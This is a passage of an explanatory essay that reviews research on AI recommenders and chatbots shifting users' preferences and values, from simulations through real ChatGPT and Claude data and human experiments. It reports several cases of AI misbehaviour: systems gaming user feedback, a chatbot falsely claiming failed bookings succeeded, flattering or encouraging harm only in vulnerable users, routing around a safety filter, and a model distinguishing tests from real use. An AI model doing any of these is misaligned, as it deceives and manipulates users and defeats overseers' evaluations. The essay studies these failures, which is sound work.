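With left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. By then the user had become more left-wing, and it showed them left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to the centrist user because it had no way to change that user's tastes. The recommender also used the strategy with four kinds of user that were not included in its training.

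The gain from polarising users was small. A recommender that already knew the strongly left-wing user's tastes, and didn't try to change them, could expect 12 clicks from 30 left-wing articles. One that spent half the session on profiling and polarising could expect at most 11.25 clicks from the other half, plus a few from the first. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude policy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of a session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Yet their recommender learned to polarise people each time they retrained it.

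The learning method Kasirzadeh and Evans used reliably finds the best policy in a problem this small, so a policy needed only a slight advantage to be learned. This may not hold for the larger systems that companies use. It is also unclear how much of the change was in what users wanted, because the paper uses "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, and clicks don't show which of these changed.

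#### Engagement by whose standards?

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much such a change would matter to the people involved. They simulated users whose preferences were represented as directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. Users with preferences around 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Following a model from economics, users drifted towards preferences that they expected to be easy to satisfy, given what the recommender had been showing them.

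One recommender maximised engagement at each step, and another maximised it over the whole interaction. The table scores what they recommended in three ways:

| Whose preferences rate the recommendations | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Their preferences at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The preferences they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

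The long-horizon recommender got more engagement by showing people things that they would originally have valued at about nothing. The random recommendations serve as a rough inaction baseline. Left to those, the users tended to drift the opposite way from where both recommenders pushed them, so the recommenders weren't just speeding up a change that was already under way. (The paper goes on to use the last two rows as the basis for a penalty on shifting preferences.)

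The short-sighted recommender moved people in the same direction, but less far. Because it ignored later engagement, that movement was an influence side effect. The long-horizon recommender better fits utility-function modification, because its higher score depended on people's new preferences.

Carroll and colleagues say that they chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not every real setting will have this property. The same caution applies to all three simulations, because their designers decided what the users wanted, how those wants would respond to each recommendation, and which wants would be easiest to serve. Under those conditions, standard algorithms learned to earn more reward by changing users' preferences, without being told to do so. The simulations don't show how often this would work on real people, and Carroll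 and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up

Experiments with language models came closer to everyday use. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the paper's tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The ratings from each round of conversations trained the chatbot for the next round.

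The researchers built four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes support for it | Encourage the user |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Claim success, ignore the error or question the trip |
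| Advice | Is undecided about trying something harmful, and will enjoy it at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Likes agreement | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned it too.

Most of this behavior is feedback gaming. The users who want drugs or political agreement wanted them before the conversation. A false claim that a booking succeeded changes what the user believes, and they will discover the error when they try to travel. The advice setting comes closer to changing wants, because the chatbot greatly increased how often undecided users chose the harmful option. But it did so by withholding facts, so it may have changed users' beliefs more than their wants.

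The closest match to utility-function modification is a minor behaviour in the booking setting. After failing to book a flight, the chatbot sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, a question that could weaken the user's desire for the trip. This is a very small example, since it concerns a single trip and the user is another language model. Williams and colleagues measured ratings and the content of the conversations, so they can't say whether such a nudge would last.

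#### Two users in a hundred

Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only some users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The background information described those users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when just 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

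The problem with such a chatbot would barely show up in an average over all users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the training even when every user was vulnerable, and when only 2 per cent were, the tests showed no difference from the original model. Finding the problem would require examining conversations with the vulnerable users.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes misread the user's situation to do so. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't establish that the model believed its justifications. But it makes the reasoning less useful as a warning, because a reader looking for bad intentions would mostly find concern for the user's well-being.

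#### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues first tried continuing the safety training by mixing standard safety data into every round, up to 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have become more confident in a chatbot that was about as harmful as before.

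The researchers then tried four versions of a filter that used the language model GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini identified most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed the filter. In the booking and advice settings, the behaviour was subtler and GPT-4o-mini often missed it.

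The most relevant results are those on booking. With the filter in place, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking at all, which was harder for the judge to flag. The filter thus blocked one way of gaming feedback, but the chatbot replaced it with something closer to changing what users want. Other filters of this kind may have the same effect, because a discouraging question about the weather, unlike a false statement, contains nothing definite for a judge to check.

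These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The experiments therefore don't test the prediction that a system earns more reward by changing people once it plans far enough ahead. They also involved no real users, partly because testing the more dangerous settings on people would be unethical. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and others in which models trained on feedback from real evaluators learned to mislead them about whether factual and coding answers were correct. That is evidence that models can learn to game feedback from real people, but the study didn't examine people's values.

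### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that had a milder form of this problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The rollout finished on Friday the 25th. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

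OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which OpenAI notes can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but found no evidence that memory did so in general.

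The checks before release failed much as Williams and colleagues' experiments would suggest. The new version did well on the standard evaluations, and a small trial indicated that users liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

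This is the clearest case of feedback gaming in a widely used product, though its cause is less certain than in an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Its account gives no evidence on whether anyone's wants changed during those few days. A chatbot that tells an angry person to send the angry email is serving a want the person already had.

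OpenAI's proposed remedy is less reassuring if the worry is that AI will change what people want. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It planned to change how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But Alice's assistant was also rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and she did not regret how it had changed her.

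### Tests of newer models

Sycophancy tests have since become a normal part of releasing a model, and the results have improved. Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Sonnet 5 found markedly less sycophancy than in the earlier Sonnet 4.6. However, the new model was slightly more prone to what the company calls "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer trying to reduce flattery can evidently overcorrect, and a chatbot that is always discouraging could also wear down someone's ambitions.

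Such scores call for caution because, according to the same report, Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects of this on behaviour, but a model that behaves differently in tests could pass a sycophancy test and still flatter real users. A model that flatters only a few vulnerable users could also pass, for the reason Williams and colleagues found, even if it didn't recognise the test.

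In another 2026 test, Anthropic measured how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could run simulated influence campaigns, using a "helpful-only" variant, a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The variant scored within the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. The test's targets were simulated, and it appears to be saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for it to distinguish between them. The result suggests that a current model could help someone manipulate the public. It provides no evidence that the model has learned to manipulate its own users for reward, because that would also depend on what its training encouraged.

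### What happens in real conversations

Simulated users can't show whether people let AI influence their values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this in real use, covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models read and classified the conversations, and the researchers worked from their figures and summaries. On a validation set, the main classifier's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time.

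Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, actions or value judgments. They count a value judgment as distorted if it isn't authentic to the person's own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. She knows that the forest is ecologically important, but in talking to an AI she comes under unconscious pressure to accept that economic needs should override it. Her value judgment is then distorted, even though she still has the facts right.

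A transcript rarely reveals someone's authentic values, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion, which arises when a person relies on the AI for moral judgments or for an understanding of their own values. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion but keeps the final say. In a moderate case, the AI regularly decides what is right or wrong. In a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI and might say they trust only its ethical guidance.

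Severe potential for value judgment distortion, in which users hand over value judgments to the chatbot, was rare, appearing in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, would still have more than 10,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was more common, at 0.076 per cent of conversations.

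The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In one group of severe cases, people repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called the partners toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave, and some users ended relationships on that basis. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

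None of this establishes that anyone's values changed. A woman who asks an AI whether her partner is abusive, is told that he is, and leaves him may be acting on values she has held all her life, and the AI's verdict could even be correct. The study recorded who made the judgment but had no earlier record of people's values for comparison.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, as when someone sent a message Claude had written and then said it "wasn't me". They found no signs of distorted value judgments in this sample, but they did find some in a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Users gave such cases far fewer thumbs-up than average, often because they had expressed regret.

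That method detects distorted value judgments mainly when people regret them, and someone as thoroughly converted as Bob would have no regrets to report. The study is therefore better at finding incomplete or temporary changes than lasting ones, and the absence of cases in its main sample is weak evidence that people's values stayed the same.

#### A rise with several possible causes

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in the rated conversations because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. In a sample of more than 500,000 from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The share stayed below 10 per cent throughout.

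The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it continued over several months, whereas a change caused only by the new models should have appeared at once. People also began discussing personal subjects more often, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rate rose within those subjects too.

Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started rating it. Better models could even produce such a trend by making fewer simple mistakes. If fewer people press thumbs-down over broken code, emotional conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback. The study can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show whether Claude had become more likely to take over people's judgments.

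#### Would training reward it?

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, actions or value judgments. They may like such conversations in the moment and regret them later, or they may have a settled wish to let someone else decide. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that left the judgment to them. Still, a developer that trained directly on such ratings, as OpenAI partly did in April 2025, would risk rewarding a chatbot for making people's judgments for them.

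Companies usually train chatbots with a model that predicts which answers people prefer (a preference model) rather than on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invite a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, for example by asking it what to do, and collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another Claude model marked the answers that did so. The researchers then used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. If it scored answers that took over the user's judgment higher than others, their share of the picks should have grown with the size of the sets.

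Their share barely changed, so on this test the preference model gave Claude little incentive to make people's value judgments for them more or less often. But the marking was unreliable, and it sometimes treated near-identical advice differently because one answer added that the user knew best. The prompts were also artificial, and choosing among 32 answers applies much weaker pressure than full training.

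## Do people's values change when they use AI?

Unlike Sharma and colleagues' conversation data, experiments can compare people's answers before and after they talk to an AI. In such experiments, talking to an AI has changed people's moral judgments, stated priorities, political opinions and choice of whom to confide in. It is much less clear whether any of these experiments changed people's underlying values.

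### Arguing about other people's misdeeds

Yue Teng and colleagues ran the most direct test, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They showed 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, eight short scenes of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. For each scene, participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then gave both ratings again. For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to change the participant's judgement of it. For the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

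The persuasive chatbot chose its side from the participant's first rating. Above 5, it argued for leniency, and below 5, for strictness. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the scenes once more. Their average immorality ratings were:

| | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
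| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first group is smaller because only some participants had rated any scene below the midpoint. After two weeks, their ratings were still about one and a half points stricter, a large change for a few short conversations.

The size of the effect in standard deviations is uncertain. The abstract gives the biggest effect at follow-up as 2.069, the results section gives 2.269, and dividing the rise in points by the standard deviation of the first ratings gives about 1.65. The change in points is therefore safer to quote, though it is still a rough estimate because it comes from only 26 people. The abstract also reports that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

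A more serious worry is regression to the mean. Any single rating is partly chance, so someone who judges a scene very harshly will probably judge it less harshly next time, whatever a chatbot tells them. In this design, the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to move anyway. A level average in the neutral condition doesn't rule this out, because it combines high and low first ratings, and falls in the high ones would cancel rises in the low ones. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis did rule it out. The neutral chats also didn't discuss the scenes, so some of the change might have come from thinking about the scenes for five minutes.

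Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that people were unaware of the persuasion. This evidence is indirect, since a person can know that a chatbot is taking a side and still like it.

The experiment measured how participants judged particular acts. Participants who had come to care less about fairness in general might also have wanted less punishment for the manager. But arguments for leniency had no significant effect on punishment ratings, and arguments for strictness raised them only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that they had told the chatbot to target only judgments of immorality, and that people judge punishment separately. They also didn't ask participants about new scenes, so the study doesn't show whether the change went beyond the cases discussed.

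### A shift that was gone by the next task

*Deflecting the Value Compass* measured something closer to values. Hasibur Rahman and colleagues gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from an online advice forum, one after another. In one, a 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a disabled younger sibling has signed a lease on a place two hours away. Participants wrote advice for each person and then filled in part of a standard values questionnaire, rating how much they resembled people in short descriptions.

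For the second dilemma only, 150 of the participants first talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbot had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations instead.

The researchers scored each person's "personal focus", the weight they gave to independence, pleasure, achievement and power minus the weight they gave to security, tradition and the good of others. Compared with the readers, people moved towards personal focus by 0.43 points after talking with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, on a scale where each item runs from 1 to 6. These are small to medium effects, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences shrank to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically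 significant.

Most of the shift came from higher ratings for achievement and power. People's raw ratings for concern for others hardly changed. How much people liked the chatbot didn't predict how much their values shifted. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading, and spending more time on a dilemma might itself change which considerations seem important.

### Why did one effect last?

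The obvious difference is that Teng's chatbot argued for a position and Rahman's chatbots did not. Two weeks later, a participant may still remember a good argument for forgiving the manager and find it just as convincing. A conversation that merely dwells on career prospects brings the topic to mind briefly but gives her no conclusion to remember. Rahman and colleagues explain their result this way, noting that a person's general ranking of values usually changes over years, while the values that influence a given decision depend on what has just come up.

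The studies also differed in what they measured. Teng's participants judged the same eight scenes every time, while Rahman's got a new dilemma and new questionnaire items at each stage. Someone who has talked herself into forgiving one manager can repeat that verdict from memory without having changed her view of nepotism. Teng's effect might have faded too if the follow-up had used new scenes, and some of Rahman's might have reappeared if participants had returned to the second dilemma.

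Regression to the mean would also produce a lasting effect. If a person's first rating was unusually harsh, their later ratings will tend to be more lenient, whether they are taken two weeks or two years later. If the further analysis didn't fully account for this, the chatbot didn't cause all of the lasting change.

The aim of the conversation probably matters most. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, without AI, in which a single 30-minute exercise meant to strengthen people's concern for others still had detectable effects four weeks later, so a deliberate attempt to change general values can work for weeks. Researchers could test whether the aim matters by having a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one discuss the same dilemmas with people, then asking those people about the old dilemmas and new ones two weeks later.

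### Opinions that combine facts and values

Much more research has looked at political opinions, which depend on both beliefs and values. Someone who wants to protect innocent people may turn against the death penalty after reading about wrongful convictions, even though what she wants hasn't changed.

Large persuasion experiments mostly find changes of this mixed kind. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that earlier studies moved attitudes by 10 percentage points or more. Its own experiments also measured behaviour. After a conversation with an AI, people were asked whether they wanted to sign a petition, and only those who completed every step were counted. The conversations had a sizeable effect on how many people signed. That makes AI persuasion more important politically, but we can't tell from a signature whether the AI changed the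 person's values or told them something they didn't know.

Writing assistants influence opinions without any apparent debate. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

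Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, ran two follow-up experiments, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those given biased autocomplete suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so their content can't account for the whole change.

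In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who had AI help again moved towards the AI's side, while those of the control group did not. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* adds that about three-quarters of the people with AI help considered the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

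Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't identify the mechanism. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in their minds. The experiments measured only short-term changes, and if the last explanation is right, the effect may fade as quickly as the one Rahman and colleagues found.

### When people come to want the AI itself

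An AI can also change how much people want to use it. Many companies would profit from such a change, so experiments on it come closer than any others done on people to the failure this article is about.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. In two experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human.

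Most of this gap came from people who talked to a stranger and found it better than they had feared. In the human group, the share preferring an AI fell from about 62 per cent before the conversation to 45.5 per cent after it. In the AI group, it rose by only about two points, from about 68 per cent. People in the human group also rated their partner as much less judgmental than they had expected.

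Some of the change was also in people's beliefs. After five minutes with the AI, people rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had predicted. Someone who confides in a chatbot because she has found it supportive may want the same thing as before and know more about where to get it.

#### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

A longer study by the same researchers, in collaboration with OpenAI, is more informative about repeated use. The researchers asked people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. The analysis covers 981 people. At the start and end of the study, participants said who they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both an AI and a human.

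| Assigned topic | Chose AI, start → end | Chose a human, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Over the whole sample the effect is small. Preference for AI rose by about 0.12 standard deviations, and preference for humans fell by about the same amount. The effect is considerably larger for people who had personal conversations. Relative to the non-personal group, their preference for AI rose by almost 13 percentage points and their preference for humans fell by almost 9. The open-ended group also moved towards AI, although its fall in preference for humans was not significantly greater than the non-personal group's. This group is the most relevant to ordinary life, because nobody had told its members to discuss their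 feelings.

People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings or expressed empathy were more likely to prefer AI at the end of the study. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours, so it could instead be that people who already liked confiding in ChatGPT drew more sympathy from it.

The study started with 2,539 people but lost many who skipped surveys or used the chatbot too little. Those who remained may have been the ones who enjoyed it, which would exaggerate how much ChatGPT appeals to people in general. Shi and colleagues also measured only what people said they would do, so they don't know whether anyone actually stopped calling a friend.

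#### Wanting something more and liking it less

A chatbot's manner can matter as well as the topic. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it act warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. They assigned 2,028 British adults to five versions, to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

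In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But people's sadness at the end of a conversation grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship in future. People felt less understood as the weeks went on, and the conversations did not discernibly improve their mental or social health.

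Psychologists say "wanting" has separated from "liking" when a person craves something more but enjoys it less. An AI rewarded when people enjoy a conversation would gain little from this change in a user, but an AI rewarded whenever people come back would gain a great deal. For the second kind of AI, causing the change would be utility-function modification.

Neither experiment rewarded the AI for making people want it. Shi and colleagues chose the topics, and Kirk and colleagues set the model's warmth by hand. The results show that people's wants respond to what a chatbot does, which must be true for an AI to benefit from changing them, but they don't show that any training process has exploited this.

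Other findings suggest how using AI might change people's values. The Transmitter describes a 2026 study in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 per cent more often than human respondents did. People trusted the flattering answers more and were more likely to return to the models that gave them, so a company that trained a chatbot to increase return visits would reward flattery. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and found that scores rose steadily by almost a point a year. Companies may have selected for this because users like it, but we can't tell that from the trend.

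### From one user to a whole population

A small change in each person can grow if AI systems learn from people whom earlier systems have influenced. Researchers can easily produce the first half of this loop, in which AI influences people, in a laboratory. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their minds on about 33 per cent of the trials in which the AI's answer differed from theirs, and almost never when it matched. The experiment tested perception, which is very different from values, but it shows how readily people defer to an AI's answer even about something they can see for themselves.

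*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models the complete feedback loop between people and AI. In the model, many people and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and consults the AI, which has learned from everyone's beliefs. People mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence. If Alice tells the AI that she thinks the number is 7, and the AI then reports something closer to 7, she becomes more confident, even though that answer partly reflects her own opinion. The AI learns from her new confidence and passes it on to others.

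Whether this matters depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. Let N be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Each trip around the loop, from people to the AI and back, multiplies the old confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If the product is 0.9, recycled confidence shrinks to about a third after ten trips, and new measurements gradually correct any error. If the product is 1.1, recycled confidence grows 2.6-fold after ten trips and 117-fold after fifty. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so they can't keep up, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a number that reflects its earliest errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that above 1, people's estimates fail to settle on the truth with probability 1. With 100 people, weights just above a tenth are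 enough to push the product past 1.

The model leaves out much of what protects real populations. Its people never talk to each other, its AI has no knowledge of its own, and nobody loses trust in the AI when their measurements contradict it. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows, so the product doesn't automatically become huge with millions of users. The model is also harder to apply to values, because there may be no correct answer for people to get wrong. Its prediction that opinions will become more uniform and harder to change does carry over to values.

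Simulations with language models in place of people behaved this way. A hundred simulated people held opinions on a topic from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, their opinions converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about humans, because one small language model played both the people and the authority, and the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority.

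#### What a year of chats shows

Qiu and colleagues then looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on ideas about morality, politics and religion. This variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo.

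The stronger evidence concerns updates. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards all three times a new version replaced an old one, as one would expect if each version had learned from people the previous version had influenced. Among the most active users, the estimated effect of updates was negative on all six measures of variety, but significant on only two. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version may change what people use the chatbot for, and people can ask about a narrower range of moral subjects without changing their minds about any of them.

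Variety may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a whole population's values could shift without becoming more alike. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, all three chatbots moved people in the same direction, but the researchers detected no sign that people's rankings of values became more alike. If everyone moves half a point towards ambition, the differences between them stay the same.

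### Years of use and deeper values

The longest of these experiments lasted four weeks. If people's general values change over years, a month is too short to see much or to tell whether small shifts add up, level off or disappear as the novelty wears off. Teng and colleagues' two-week follow-up came after 20 minutes of persuasion in total, so we can infer little from it about someone who consults the same assistant every day for five years.

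Researchers have also not tracked whether a change in values affects how people live. Someone may rate ambition more highly on a questionnaire, but if her values have changed, the change should show up in several parts of her life, such as the jobs she applies for and the time she gives to her family. It should also persist after she gets correct information and after a few months without the AI. Most of these studies checked for none of these signs, and no study checked for all of them. A questionnaire about values doesn't establish whether she would endorse the change, either.

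Longer studies will face a problem with comparison groups, because people who avoid AI altogether are already unusual and live among people who use it. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* gives the example of a family member whose certainty about politics, fed by AI, lowers everyone's standards of evidence at home. Relatives who never use a chatbot have also drifted, so comparing them with users would make the effect look smaller than it is. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials on their own chatbots, since the companies have the users and long records that outside researchers lack.

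Even a ten-year trial of this kind would only measure how much people's values change. To find out whether AI systems change people's values because their training rewarded it, researchers would have to vary what a chatbot's training rewards, for example enjoyment in one version and return visits in another, and then track the values of each version's users.

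## How does this failure compare with other near misses?

Alice is content with fast food because her assistant changed what she wants. In the other near misses that writers on AI safety describe, the AI damages the things people care about without changing what they want. The original error can be just as small in those cases, but people are more likely to notice that something has gone wrong.

### A flipped sign

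Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering in the far future, gives the simplest example in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. People tell an AI to maximise V, its perfect copy of humanity's utility function, but a cosmic ray strikes the computer and changes V to −V. The AI then fills every galaxy it can reach with whatever people value least, which is by definition the worst possible outcome.

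A more complete copy of human values makes this outcome worse. If campaigners had first persuaded humanity to care about insects, the AI would torment insects too. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix errors caused by cosmic rays, and separate teams could check each other's work for a missing minus sign.

Programmers have made this mistake, though. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a code change reversed the sign of the reward for a model that was learning to write positive text. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that kept the model's writing close to natural language. As a result, the model wrote fluently and as negatively as it could.

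Tomasik gives a human parallel. In 2016, hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A member of the campaign's IT staff meant to reply that the email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got in. Either a correct reply or a meaningless one would have kept them out.

An AI's preferences can also reverse without a misplaced minus sign. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes one that was trained further on 1,000 harmful preferences from a single subject area. Its preferences then reversed in seven other areas, and more completely than those of the underlying language model did after training on the same data. This shows that 1,000 examples can be enough to cause a reversal, but not how often reversals happen by accident, because the data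 was deliberately harmful.

Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on a website about AI alignment, recommends keeping AI designs far away from this error. One idea is to add a decoy to the AI's values, so that it considers a piece of paper with a meaningless code on it the worst thing in the world. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe with harmless paper. The article rejects this idea because the AI would realise that only the decoy makes such paper a danger, and would remove the decoy. The article prefers that early AI systems never represent human values in full. They could label death and everything worse than death "bad", without distinguishing between them, and a flipped AI would then have no information about which outcomes are worse than death. A commenter objects that an AI like this, if it had to choose, wouldn't care whether it caused death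 or something worse.

This advice conflicts with what would protect people's wants. In one version of the story of Maria, the retired teacher, she kept working on her book but drifted away from church because her assistant booked interviews on Sunday mornings. The assistant's model left out her wish about how she changes, and adding it would make the model more complete. The conflict is probably small, since Arbital's advice is mainly meant to prevent outcomes worse than death, and a model could include Maria's wish without describing any of those.

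### Minds that suffer by mistake

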